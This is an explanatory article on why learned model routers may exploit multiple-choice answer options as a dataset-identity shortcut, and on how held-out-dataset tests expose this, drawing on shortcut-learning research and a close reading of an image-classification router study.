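# Answer options as a shortcut: why a learned selector can fail on new datasets, and how to test for it

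## Selectors, answer options and shortcuts

A selector is a trained model that reads an input and chooses what will process it, such as a tool, a database or another model. A selector that chooses which model answers a query is called a router, and the model it picks is the answering model. Routers exist because models differ in price and in which questions they get right, so sending every query to one model either wastes money or gets more questions wrong than necessary. Routers are already in commercial use. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 among the products with a built-in router, and *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tests six commercial routers, including those of OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure.

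Developers train and test routers largely on public datasets of questions, many of which are multiple choice. The answer options are meant for the model that answers the question. If the router receives them too, it may learn to recognise which dataset the question comes from and choose a model on that basis. This doesn't work on datasets that were not in the training data.

### One query through a router

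In *Routing Beyond Task Categories*, Tariq and Guinan (2026) routed biology questions from LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark, among four current models. Suppose one question gives a stretch of DNA and asks which of four enzymes cuts it. The full prompt contains an instruction to reason, the question, the four enzyme names in shuffled order with letters, and an extra option to decline to answer.

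Before any of the four models runs, the router turns the query into numbers. One of Tariq and Guinan's routers uses the task category and six simple features, which describe the length of the input, the numbers and sequences in it, and the number and length of the answer options. It uses these to estimate each model's probability of answering correctly, then chooses the cheapest model whose probability clears a set threshold or, if none does, the model with the highest probability. The chosen model, for example Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, receives the full prompt and returns a letter, which a scoring program compares with the answer key. Refusals and abstentions get no credit.

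Haiku received the whole prompt, while the router received the number and length of the options but not their wording. In a follow-up, Tariq and Guinan gave another router an embedding of the full text, including the options. An embedding is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *SeLMRoute* (2026) describes a more indirect design, in which a separate model answers sixteen fixed questions about the query and the router receives only the probabilities of those answers.

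A developer can delete the answer options from the router's copy of the prompt and leave them in the answering model's copy. Cooper, Kato and colleagues (2024) did this in *Rethinking VLMs and LLMs for Image Classification* with a router for image models, which need the list because they score each option against the picture. Their router did better on unfamiliar datasets with the options hidden, and they suggested a shortcut as one possible explanation.

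### Learning from records

To train a router, developers usually run every candidate model on every training query and record the results. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) contains 405,467 such records, each with the prompt, the model's name, its response, whether the response was correct, and what it cost. The correctness results for one query form a row of ones and zeros, with one entry per model. In an example from *RouterEval* (2025), [1, 1, 0] means that the first two of three models answered correctly, so either is a good choice.

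The router learns to predict this row from the query. It only has to predict which models are likely to answer correctly, without working out the answer itself. A very simple router finds the forty training queries most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. Many routers also subtract a penalty for cost, which we can ignore here.

A router's accuracy is the share of queries that its chosen models answer correctly. In the notation of Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, slightly simplified, let Y(i, m) be 1 if model m answers query i correctly and 0 if it does not, and let r(i) be the model that the router picks for query i. Over N queries:

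router accuracy = (1/N) × Σ Y(i, r(i))

oracle accuracy = (1/N) × Σ max over m of Y(i, m)

The oracle is an imaginary router with access to all the results in advance. It gets a query right whenever at least one model does, so no real router with the same models can beat it. Routers are also compared with the best single model, a baseline that sends every query to the model with the highest average score on the training data. A router that is no more accurate than this baseline is useful only if it costs less.

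In a small case from Tariq and Guinan, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each got 30 of 40 questions right. Both were right on 27, each was right alone on three, and both failed on seven. The oracle therefore scores 33, so a router could gain at most three questions over either model alone. The best router they tried scored 30, the same as either model alone. The routers that used both models chose Gemini on all six questions that only one model got right.

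On larger collections there is more to gain. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) collects the averages from LLMRouterBench, where the candidates were 20 small models and the queries came from 15 datasets:

| Method | How it chooses | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any model, by lot | 48.79 |
| Best single model | The same model every time | 68.01 |
| Best router tested | Learned from records | 71.94 |
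| Dataset oracle | For each dataset, the model that scored best on it | 73.10 |
| Oracle | For each query, a model that got it right | 91.64 |

Li and colleagues pick their best single model from the test results, which makes it a slightly stronger baseline than one picked on training data.

The oracle figure can mislead on multiple-choice questions because it gives credit for lucky guesses. On WinoGrande, a RouterBench dataset whose questions have two options, the best of the eleven models scores 85.8% and the oracle 100%. But eleven models guessing independently at random would give an oracle of 99.95%, so the 100% is very weak evidence of what routing could achieve. On Lu and colleagues' own benchmark, luck does not explain the whole gap between the oracle and the routers. When they judged each model on the majority of ten attempts instead of one, the oracle fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%,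 still far above any router.

The best router scores 1.16 points below the dataset oracle, even though the oracle makes one decision per dataset and ignores everything else about the query. Li and colleagues infer that much of what routers gain may come from coarse distinctions, such as telling mathematics from code. That distinction should also help on new mathematics questions. But a router would get much the same score by telling one mathematics dataset from another, which might not help on new datasets at all.

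### Shortcuts

The review *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many failures of this kind under one name. It describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. The cue that such a rule relies on is also called a shortcut. It predicts the right output in the training data but not in other data for the same task.

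One of their examples is a pneumonia detector. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the NIH, so the source of a scan was a strong predictor of pneumonia. A network can also detect that source. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital system, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the scans from these two.

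The pneumonia detector's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing). Ranking scans by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. The detector reached 0.931 on new scans from the two hospital systems it was trained on and 0.815 on scans from a third system, in Indiana.

Geirhos and colleagues seem a little harsh in saying that the network managed this without learning much about pneumonia. The hospital cue is useless within a single hospital system, yet the detector still scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The Indiana result is no worse than those scores. The 0.931 is inflated because it combines a real ability to read X-rays with an ability to recognise hospitals.

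Zech and colleagues also tested this explanation. They built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but split the cases differently between the two systems. When both systems had equal rates, the detector performed consistently in Indiana. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score rose on the systems it was trained on but not in Indiana.

A learned selector can take a closely similar shortcut in routing. Just as a pneumonia classifier can identify the hospital and rely on its pneumonia rate, a selector can identify the dataset, possibly from the answer options, and choose the model that happens to do best on it.

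### New examples and new datasets

Ordinary overfitting is a different problem. An overfitted router has learned peculiarities of individual training queries, so its accuracy drops on new queries, even those from a familiar dataset. The standard way to detect this is to set aside a random part of each dataset, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the part set aside. This is an in-distribution test, meaning that the examples are new but come from datasets used in training. Hu and colleagues tested their learned routers this way, training on 70% of each task's data and testing on the other 30%.

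A model that relies on a shortcut will pass that test, because the cue is connected with the right choice in the test part just as it is in the training part. This is how the pneumonia detector got its 0.931. Exposing the shortcut requires a held-out-dataset test, in which the developer trains the model without any examples from one dataset, tests it on that dataset, and repeats this for each dataset.

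The two tests can give very different results for the same method. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, ran both on routers that work from embeddings. In distribution, the simple method of copying the most similar training queries did about as well as more elaborate ones. One reason is that similar queries mostly came from the same dataset. On RouterBench, 95.5% of the hundred nearest neighbours did. When they held out each dataset in turn, the method scored 0.6615 on a measure that combines correctness and cost, no better than the best single model's 0.6618. With cost left out of the measure, none of the routers they evaluated beat the best single model on held-out datasets.

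A router can do poorly on a held-out dataset without having used a shortcut. The new dataset may pose a task unlike anything in training, or the models may rank differently on it for reasons that can't be detected from the prompt. A poor result shows that the router fails to transfer, but finding out why takes further experiments, like those Zech and colleagues ran when they varied the pneumonia rates.

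### Two things the options can give away

Answer options can leak two kinds of information, and discussions of multiple-choice datasets easily run them together.

Answer options can give away the correct answer. If question writers tend to make the right option longer and more carefully qualified than the wrong ones, a model can score above chance without reading the question. Scores on the dataset then overstate the ability of models that exploit this pattern.

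Answer options can also leak dataset identity, meaning which dataset an example comes from. They can do this without leaking the answer, and vice versa. In a dataset of animal photographs where every question has the same list of ten animals, the list cannot leak the answer because it is the same for every photograph. But if no other training dataset has that list, it identifies the dataset perfectly. Conversely, if the right option tends to be the longest in every dataset, length leaks the answer but does not help tell the datasets apart. The two leaks also need different remedies, since shuffling the options removes any clue to the answer in their order, but the ten animal names still identify the dataset.

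For a selector, the second leak is the main danger. Given those ten names, a router can learn to send the query to whichever model did best on the animal photographs, which is a good choice in an in-distribution test. But if a new dataset has the same task, naming the animal in a picture, and a different list of animals, the learned rule no longer applies. The router may then rely on the most similar list it saw in training, which may belong to a dataset where a different model was best.

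Commercial routers seem to sort queries by source. Wang and colleagues measured how closely a router's choice of model follows the source of the query, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect match). Thirteen of the fourteen router settings they tested scored between 0.36 and 0.79, and most of the routers sent nearly all the queries from a given source to one model. The researchers warn that such a router depends on the make-up of its training data, so if the mathematics questions in that data were hard, it will send even trivial ones to an expensive model. Their measurements do not show which part of the prompt the routers respond to. It could be the answer options, but the topic, length and phrasing of a question can also indicate its source.

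## How answer options come to stand for the dataset

The same answer options, or options with the same pattern, recur throughout a training dataset, and one model is often the best choice for most of that dataset. A router can therefore use the options in place of the question.

### From a list of options to a choice of model

The image datasets that Cooper and colleagues used show how distinctive options can be. OOD-CV contains photographs of ten kinds of object. Each of its training records has some numbers describing the image, a question such as "What is this?", and a list of options that includes a car, a sofa and a train. CIFAR-100 uses the same question wordings but lists 100 classes, so the list is enough to tell the two datasets apart. Other datasets have no fixed list, but their options follow a pattern. In Visual Genome Relation, the two options for a picture differ only in word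 order, such as "a dog behind a fence" and "a fence behind a dog".

The second regularity, that one model tends to be best for a whole dataset, is also well supported. Li and colleagues found that models such as Intern-S1-mini and Qwen3-8B often led on mathematics datasets, and Qwen-Coder and Fin-R1 on code. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) ran fourteen models twice on 294 questions of seven types and counted an answer only if it was correct both times. Routing could improve on the best single model for 29 questions, and giving each task type one fixed model gained 21 of those. Each task type came from a single source, so the gain may come from the task or from the dataset. The 21 is also slightly inflated, because Lee chose each type's model and scored it on the same 42 questions.

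How a developer chooses training labels can strengthen the link. When several models classified an image correctly, Cooper and colleagues labelled the example with whichever of them had the best average on that dataset with that question wording. When every model failed, they used the one with the best average among all the models. If the best model on a dataset gets 85% of the queries right, this rule makes it the label for at least 85% of them, so a router that has recognised the dataset has little left to learn.

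Finer distinctions between queries would help routers more, but routers barely learn them. On RouterBench, Lu and colleagues found that queries that at most three models answered correctly made up 13% of the total but 64% of the gap between routers and the oracle. They argue that routers mostly learn coarse patterns of which models are strong. Consistent with this, a simple method that copies from the most similar training queries ranked in the top two of 21 methods on all five of their benchmarks.

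If answer options make up much of a new query's text, a router that copies the model choices for the most similar training queries will mostly copy from queries with similar options. A neural network doesn't look up training queries, but it also tends to make similar choices for similar inputs. Either way, the new dataset gets the model that suited the training dataset with the most similar options. Wang and colleagues found that commercial routers match queries by meaning and ignore their difficulty, so these routers may work in much the same way.

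### A worked example

Suppose a router chooses between two models and trains on equal numbers of queries from datasets A and B. Model 1 scores 85% on A and 60% on B. Model 2 scores 65% on A and 80% on B. Each dataset has its own answer options, so the options identify the dataset perfectly. The question text indicates the better model for that kind of task 90% of the time. We assume the cases where the text indicates the wrong model are unrelated to which queries the models get right.

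A router that follows the options always picks model 1 on A and model 2 on B. Its average is (85 + 80) / 2 = 82.5%. A router that follows the question picks the wrong model a tenth of the time:

on A: 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 65 = 83%

on B: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78%

Its average is 80.5%, so the options rule scores two points higher in training and in an in-distribution test.

Suppose the task in a new dataset is like B's, so both models score as they did on B, but the options look like A's. The options rule picks model 1 every time and scores 60%. The question rule still picks model 2 on nine queries out of ten and scores 78%.

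| What the router does | A (%) | B (%) | Average of A and B (%) | New dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks model 1 | 85 | 60 | 72.5 | 60 |
| Always picks model 2 | 65 | 80 | 72.5 | 80 |
| Follows the options | 85 | 80 | 82.5 | 60 |
| Follows the question | 83 | 78 | 80.5 | 78 |

Picking a model by coin toss would score 70% on the new dataset, and the router that did best in testing scores lower than that.

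A router that learns only from A and B can't avoid this by using both cues. Whenever the question and the options point to different choices in that data, the options point to the correct one, so even a perfect learner with unlimited queries from A and B would end up ignoring the question.

In the example, the question text is as good a guide on the new dataset as on the old ones. This favors the question rule, because real question text would probably lose some of its reliability too.

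### Why training favours easy cues

In the example, the options are also the better predictor. Real options may be less reliable, for instance because two datasets share a list. If the options indicated the right model only 85% of the time, following them would score 79.5% in training, one point less than following the question. An ideal learner would then follow the question, but a neural network might still follow the options if they are easier to learn.

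In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the right label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. To study each separately, they generated artificial data with two cues. The core cue gave the right label 90% of the time. The shortcut cue was at most equally predictive, but they made it more available by scaling it up in the input. They then compared small trained networks with the statistically best classifier for the same data.

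When the two cues were equally predictive, the networks relied too heavily on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied on it even though it was less predictive than the other cue. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the more available cue, while linear models, which can only add up weighted inputs, had very little.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for a very wide network with one hidden layer, using several approximations. The network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product a × μ, where a is the cue's strength in the input and μ is a measure of its predictivity. The value of μ is 1.28 for a cue that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, so options that are right 85% of the time would outweigh a question that is right 90% of the time if they were more than about 1.24 times as strong in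 the input. The exact figure shouldn't be applied to a real router, but it suggests that a modest advantage in availability can be enough for a less predictive cue to outweigh a more predictive one.

In images, size is one source of availability. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and it relied on the background more than the background's predictivity justified. Its accuracy on birds with misleading backgrounds rose when they enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. A list of 100 classes next to a three-word question seems comparable to a large background, but this is only an analogy because their experiments did not include text.

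Researchers also describe the problem as simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones, or instead of them. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case. Several features in the training data were each enough to determine the label. Scrambling the simplest feature at test time reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, and scrambling all the others made no difference. A fixed list of options is about as simple as a cue in text can be, since one distinctive word may be enough to recognise it.

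*Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, raises the possibility that networks are biased towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, rather than towards simple ones. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis in which a misleading feature is learned first if it is both frequent and strong. The distinction hardly matters for a router, because a fixed list of answer options is simple and also appears in every query of its dataset. Availability is also not entirely separate from predictivity, since a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the right label in experiments in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026).

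Many routers are themselves language models, and these have the same bias. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) notes that a model can often predict a text from several features, including particular words, templates, style and topic, and argues that it relies on the easiest one.

Simplicity bias is not always harmful. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares optimizers, which adjust a network's weights during training, on images of digits with an added pixel that hints at the label. When the pixel was faint, the optimizer with the stronger simplicity bias did better because the digit was the dominant cue. When the pixel was bright, it did worse than Muon, a newer optimizer that learned both cues at once. These results suggest that a developer needs to know how strong the shortcut is before choosing an optimizer to fix the problem.

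*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between how much description a rule needs and how much is needed for the data it fails to predict. A simple rule wins when there is little data, but a complex rule can win with more data if it predicts well enough to justify its extra complexity. If a rule based on the options were right 85% of the time and one based on the question 90%, enough additional queries from A and B should shift the router towards the question. More queries from A and B would not do this in the original example, because the options rule is simpler and also predicts better. The router would abandon that rule only if it were trained on datasets that break the link between options and models.

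### Which option shortcuts models learn first

Research on question-answering models, rather than routers, gives some idea of how quickly a network can learn a regularity in the options. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) compares two shortcuts on RACE and ReClor, two multiple-choice reading datasets. The first is to choose the option containing a word that tends to appear in correct answers. The word with the strongest link was "and" in RACE and "a" in ReClor. The second is to choose the option that shares the most words with the passage and question.

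Shinoda and colleagues trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, only on questions where two shortcuts, word overlap and a tell-tale word, both gave the right answer. They then tested the models on questions where only one of the shortcuts worked. Early in training the models did better where word overlap worked, but by the end they did better where the tell-tale word did. The researchers suggest that such models may be able to detect overlap from the start, whereas they need hundreds of training steps to pick up a correlation peculiar to one dataset.

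They also measured how easy each shortcut was to learn, as the number of bits needed to transmit the right answers using a model that learns as it goes. Fewer bits mean easier learning. For BERT on RACE, the tell-tale word needed 0.52 kilobits and word overlap needed 4.16. The gap was much smaller on ReClor, at 0.33 and 0.55 kilobits. The tell-tale word was therefore easier to learn than word overlap on both datasets, even though the models did not use it first.

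These shortcuts reveal the correct answer, while the router's shortcut reveals which dataset the question came from, so the results don't carry over directly. But they show that networks can learn to exploit dataset-specific patterns in answer options, even one as slight as the word "and".

Shinoda and colleagues also varied the share of training questions that were counter-examples, meaning questions on which a shortcut fails. On RACE, BERT did equally well with and without the tell-tale word once that share reached 80%. For word overlap, which is a harder shortcut to learn, the share had to reach 90%. For a router, a counter-example would be a query that has A's options but for which B's model is the better choice. A collection in which every option list belongs to one dataset has very few of these, because each dataset's usual best model is the best choice for nearly all of its queries.

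### Guessing where a text comes from

The mechanism also requires that a network can recognise datasets from their text. Computer-vision researchers began testing a similar ability with images in 2011, in an experiment called "Name That Dataset!" where people and classifiers guessed which dataset a picture came from. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with text, and classifiers do well even when the datasets look alike.

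*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) studies large collections of web pages that language-model developers filter in similar ways. A small language model identified which of three such collections a passage came from 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On two of them, C4 and FineWeb, it reached 88%, while two machine-learning researchers who had studied examples averaged 63%. The classifier's accuracy fell to 72% when line breaks, list markers and other formatting were removed, and to 66%, still above chance, when another model rewrote the passages with little formatting. Mansour and Heckel conclude that format, vocabulary and content all contribute and that no single feature explains the result.

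People's prompts to chatbots are closer to what a router receives. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, took seven collections of conversations, hid the chatbot's replies and deleted markers that could reveal the source, such as placeholders for people's names. They then trained a linear classifier on a language model's internal representation of the users' messages. It identified the correct collection 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing.

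On three of the collections the classifier scored 72.5%, and Suh and Chang varied its input to find out why. It scored 68.8% when given only the user's first message, but 38.8% when given only the number of turns and words. The second score is barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing, so the information lies in the text itself. The classifier still scored 65.3% when trained on only 400 conversations per collection. When Suh and Chang made pairs of collections alike in topic, purpose and length, accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points.

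A router that works from embeddings receives much the same kind of input as this classifier, so it can probably identify the dataset easily. Neither experiment used answer options, but a fixed list of them should make the dataset easier to identify, because it appears in every query. When Suh and Chang restored the deleted markers, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.7%, even though the markers appeared in only half the conversations of one collection, 28% of another and about 1% of the third. The experiments also imply that deleting the options won't hide which dataset a query came from.

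Recognising a dataset does harm only if it helps the network predict the label. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied such a case. The task was to sort prompts into two classes, but most datasets contained only one class, so identifying one of those datasets also revealed the label. A classifier trained to name the dataset was right 96.6% of the time. The classifiers trained on the task had an AUC of 0.996 on new prompts from the training datasets and 0.912 on held-out datasets. A gap also appeared on datasets that contained both classes, so the one-class datasets do not explain all of it. For a router, a dataset on which one model is nearly always the right choice is much like a dataset with only one class.

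### When matching by options does no harm

Matching a new dataset to a familiar one is often sensible. Lists of animals usually accompany pictures of animals, and options that are all strings of DNA suggest a question about molecular biology. If similar options indicate similar tasks, and the same model is best on similar tasks, then reusing the model chosen for the most similar familiar list works well. Cooper and colleagues expected the options to help their router in this way.

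One case of matching was fairly benign. With OOD-CV held out, a router that had no access to the answer options sent all of the OOD-CV queries to the model that was best on CIFAR-100, where the task is also to name an object. This scored 85.9%, compared with 89.3% for the best model on OOD-CV and 81.4% for the average model. The router must have made the match from the rest of its input. The version with options also scored 85.9%.

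Suppose we have many new datasets with tasks like B's in the worked example, and let q be the share of them whose options lead the router to model 2. The options rule then scores 60 + 20q on average. It beats the question rule's 78% only if q is above 0.9, so the options must lead the router to the right model more often than the question does. Options such as "yes" and "no" are unlikely to be that reliable, because they can follow a question about grammar, arithmetic or a photograph. If a router groups these questions together, there is no reason to expect the same model to be best for all of them.

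A wrong match also does little harm when the models are nearly equal, because the loss is the difference between them. In the example, that difference is 20 points on B. If a router will only receive queries from the datasets it was trained on, the options rule is better, by 82.5% to 80.5%.

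## The image-classification router that did better without the options

The direct evidence that hiding the options can help a router on new datasets comes from a side experiment by Cooper and colleagues. They mainly wanted to know whether image models classify better when they include a large language model, and they built a router because the answer depended on the dataset. The paper dates from October 2024, but the work is older. They compared their router with GPT-4V, then OpenAI's new image model, in November 2023, a week after developers got access to it.

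### Seven models and ten datasets

Four of the seven answering models work without a large language model. CLIP, BLIP and two sizes of LiT turn the picture and each option into lists of numbers, then choose the option whose numbers best match the picture's. The other three, PNP-VQA and two sizes of Flamingo, pass information about the picture to a language model and choose the option it rates most probable. Flamingo uses the same image-processing part as CLIP, and PNP-VQA uses BLIP's, so the researchers could see what the language model added.

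The wording of the options affects how well the models answer. CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from about 45% to 69% when the researchers rewrote labels such as "aquarium_fish" in ordinary English.

The table lists the ten datasets, with the number of test images and the best model for each. Accuracies are averages over several question wordings.

| Dataset | Task | Options | Images | Best model (%) |
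|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Name the object | 100 classes | 10,000 | LiT, smaller (74.8) |
| OOD-CV | Name the object, seen in unusual conditions | 10 classes | 21,502 | CLIP (89.4) |
| Weather | Name the weather | 4 classes | 226 | CLIP (92.0) |
| Skin Cancer | Spot melanoma | 2 classes | 196 | Flamingo, larger (58.2) |
| Hateful Memes | Judge whether a meme is hateful | 2 classes | 3,000 | LiT, larger (52.5) |
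| ScienceQA | Answer a school science question | Differ by question | 2,017 | Flamingo, smaller (50.6) |
| Visual Genome Attribution | Match properties to objects | Differ by question | 5,736 | Flamingo, larger (89.0) |
| Visual Genome Relation | Put two objects in the right relation | Differ by question | 4,753 | Flamingo, larger (60.6) |
| Abstract Scenes VQA | Answer a question about a clip-art scene | Differ by question | 30,000 | PNP-VQA (42.0) |
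| Binary Abstract Scenes | The same, with yes-or-no questions | Yes, no | 11,327 | PNP-VQA (57.8) |

The models without a language model mostly did better at recognising objects and scenes, and those with one mostly did better at reasoning and outside knowledge. On Weather, for example, CLIP scored 92.0% and the smaller Flamingo 54.4%, while on Abstract Scenes VQA, PNP-VQA scored 42.0% and BLIP 16.6%. But averaged over the ten datasets, all seven models fall between 54.5% and 57.3%. This suits a router, because no model is much better overall but the right one for a given dataset can be far better than the rest. Skin Cancer and Hateful Memes are exceptions, because every model was close to chance on them.

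### How they trained the routers

Running every model on every image with several question wordings gave more than 2.5 million records. Cooper and colleagues dropped the wordings that did not work for all seven models. They then assigned one model as the label for each remaining pair of image and wording, using their rule that favours models with a high average on the dataset. This left about 280,000 training examples.

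The router is a language model that receives only text, not the image itself. For one OOD-CV photograph, the input starts with image metadata, which gives the dimensions (270 by 317 pixels, with three colour channels) and the mean and spread of the values in each channel. The question, the list of options and an end marker follow. The router learns to produce the name of the best model as the next word, in this case CLIP.

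To find out which parts of this input helped, the researchers trained routers with and without the options and with and without the metadata.

Their main router was GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They fine-tuned it (continued its training on the new task) for 5,000 steps with one example per step, so it trained on at most 5,000 of the 280,000 examples. They also fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA for 500 steps of two examples, changing only a small set of added weights. Such short training could favour whatever cue is easiest to learn, although they do not examine this. They evaluated each router at intervals during training and kept the best version. They do not say which data they used to choose it, and choosing on the held-out dataset would inflate the results.

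The held-out-dataset test used ten routers for each version of the input, one for each dataset. The in-distribution test used routers trained on 80% of the examples from all ten datasets, with 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

### Results with and without the options

The table shows the average accuracy over the ten datasets, with the average weighted by dataset size in brackets.

| Router | Test | Image metadata | Options shown (%) | Options hidden (%) |
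|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Held-out | Yes | 60.2 (57.3) | 63.7 (64.9) |
| GPT-2 | Held-out | No | 61.4 (59.9) | 62.2 (63.9) |
| LLaMA | Held-out | Yes | 60.6 (62.4) | 63.0 (65.8) |
| LLaMA | Held-out | No | 60.4 (57.1) | 63.8 (65.9) |
| GPT-2 | In-distribution | Yes | 65.2 (68.4) | 64.4 (68.6) |
| GPT-2 | In-distribution | No | 65.7 (66.8) | 66.4 (67.2) |

On held-out datasets, the routers did better without the options in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.5 points. The weighted gains were larger, from 3.4 to 8.8 points. In distribution, the options changed the results by less than a point, and they helped or hurt depending on whether the router also had the metadata.

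The paper reports one figure for each condition, with no repeated training runs or margins of error, so it is hard to say how much of a one- or two-point gap is due to chance. The four held-out comparisons also use the same ten datasets, and one of these, Abstract Scenes VQA, accounts for about three quarters of the 3.5-point gain.

Even with the options, GPT-2 was a useful router. It scored 60.2%, compared with 54.9% for picking a model at random and 59.1% for running all seven models and taking the most common answer. Cooper and colleagues do not report a best single model, but no model averaged more than 57.3% in their main results, which include a few wordings that the router experiments left out. Without the options, the router scored 63.7%, close to the dataset oracle's 66.1%. The oracle that chooses a model separately for each image would score 92.9%.

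The router without options also did well against much larger systems on a small sample of 365 images. It averaged 64.8%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-4V and 53.1% for HuggingGPT, which uses GPT-3 to pick models from their descriptions. According to the paper's text, the router beat HuggingGPT on nine of ten datasets, but the paper's table shows six wins, one tie and three losses. Each dataset had at most 40 images in the sample, so these counts are weak evidence.

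### Which models the routers chose

Cooper and colleagues drew heat maps of how often the router chose each model on each held-out dataset, and compared them with how often each model was the label in the training data. The router chose the smaller LiT, the best model on CIFAR-100, for every OOD-CV image. The researchers conclude that the router treated OOD-CV as most similar to CIFAR-100. They report similar patterns for the two Visual Genome datasets. They think similar prompts let the router transfer what it has learned from one dataset to another with a similar task.

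The design made such transfer fairly easy. Six of the datasets form pairs with the same question wordings: CIFAR-100 and OOD-CV, the two Visual Genome datasets, and the two Abstract Scenes datasets. When the researchers held out any one of these six, its partner was still in the training data. In the Visual Genome and Abstract Scenes pairs, the same model was also best on both datasets. The researchers take the small gap between the held-out result (63.7%) and the in-distribution result (64.4%) as a sign that the router generalises well, but it might do less well on a dataset with no such partner.

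The heat maps also show that routers with the options were more likely than those without them to choose the wrong type of model, for example one with a language model for a recognition task. The researchers suggest that the type of task is easier to determine from the question alone. The maps for LLaMA show the same tendency.

### What the authors make of it

Cooper and colleagues had expected the options to help. After seeing the results, they write that "one possible explanation" is that the options are very specific to each dataset, so they act as shortcuts and lead to overfitting. None of their experiments tests this explanation separately.

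Abstract Scenes VQA shows how the shortcut could work. Without the options, the GPT-2 router with metadata scored 42.3% there, the same as the dataset oracle. With the options it scored 16.1%, so it must usually have chosen something other than PNP-VQA, the best model for that dataset. The closest dataset in its training data was Binary Abstract Scenes, where PNP-VQA is also best but the options are always "yes" and "no". A router that had learned to associate PNP-VQA with those two words, instead of with questions about clip-art scenes, would fail in this way when the options changed.

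But deleting the options could have helped for other reasons. It also makes the input much shorter and puts the question right before the point where the router names a model. A long list in between could make the question harder to use, especially for a small model after brief training, even if the router had learned nothing about particular lists. If so, any irrelevant text of the same length would do similar harm. The in-distribution results are some evidence against this, since the list was just as long there and did little damage, but they don't rule it out, because a router that recognises a familiar dataset needs the question less.

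### Image metadata as a comparison

The metadata is a useful comparison because it can also reveal the dataset. Every CIFAR-100 image is 32 by 32 pixels, so the dimensions may be enough to identify the dataset. If every field that reveals the dataset were harmful, the metadata should have reduced accuracy on held-out datasets too.

For GPT-2 without the options, it did the opposite, raising the average from 62.2% to 63.7%. Most of the gain came from Weather, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 84.1%. The heat maps show that the router with metadata always chose CLIP for Weather, while the router without it chose CLIP and BLIP equally often, and BLIP is about twelve points worse on that dataset. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the router may have learned to avoid BLIP for images like those in Weather, because BLIP was often the label for Skin Cancer images in training. Those images look very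 different from photographs of the sky, and even crude colour statistics could separate the two.

Adding metadata helped less consistently than hiding the options. When GPT-2 also had the options, metadata lowered its average from 61.4% to 60.2%. When LLaMA didn't have the options, metadata lowered its average slightly, from 63.8% to 63.0%, and its Weather score fell from 86.4% to 76.1%, about as much as GPT-2's had risen. The Weather results are also very imprecise. All the held-out scores for that dataset are multiples of 1/88, which suggests the test had 88 cases, probably 22 photographs with four wordings each. If so, GPT-2's ten-point gain amounts to nine cases.

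The metadata results show that a field can carry information about the dataset without doing harm on average, and that its effect can depend on the router and the other fields. They do not show that colour statistics help routers in general.

### Later work

Cooper and colleagues posted their paper as a preprint on 3 October 2024. Its record lists one version and no journal reference, and nobody seems to have replicated the comparison with and without options. Routing between image models had long lacked a systematic and reproducible benchmark, according to *VL-RouterBench* (2025), which set out to provide a standard one.

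Studies of the paper's original question, how image classifiers with and without large language models compare, have reached conflicting conclusions. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, trace the conflicts to how researchers run the tests. One problem they identify is discarding answers that are not on the list of classes. Cooper and colleagues avoided this because their seven models could only choose from the list. Their ranking of models from before 2024 is still a poor guide to current ones, but their comparison of router inputs only requires models with different strengths, regardless of which is best.

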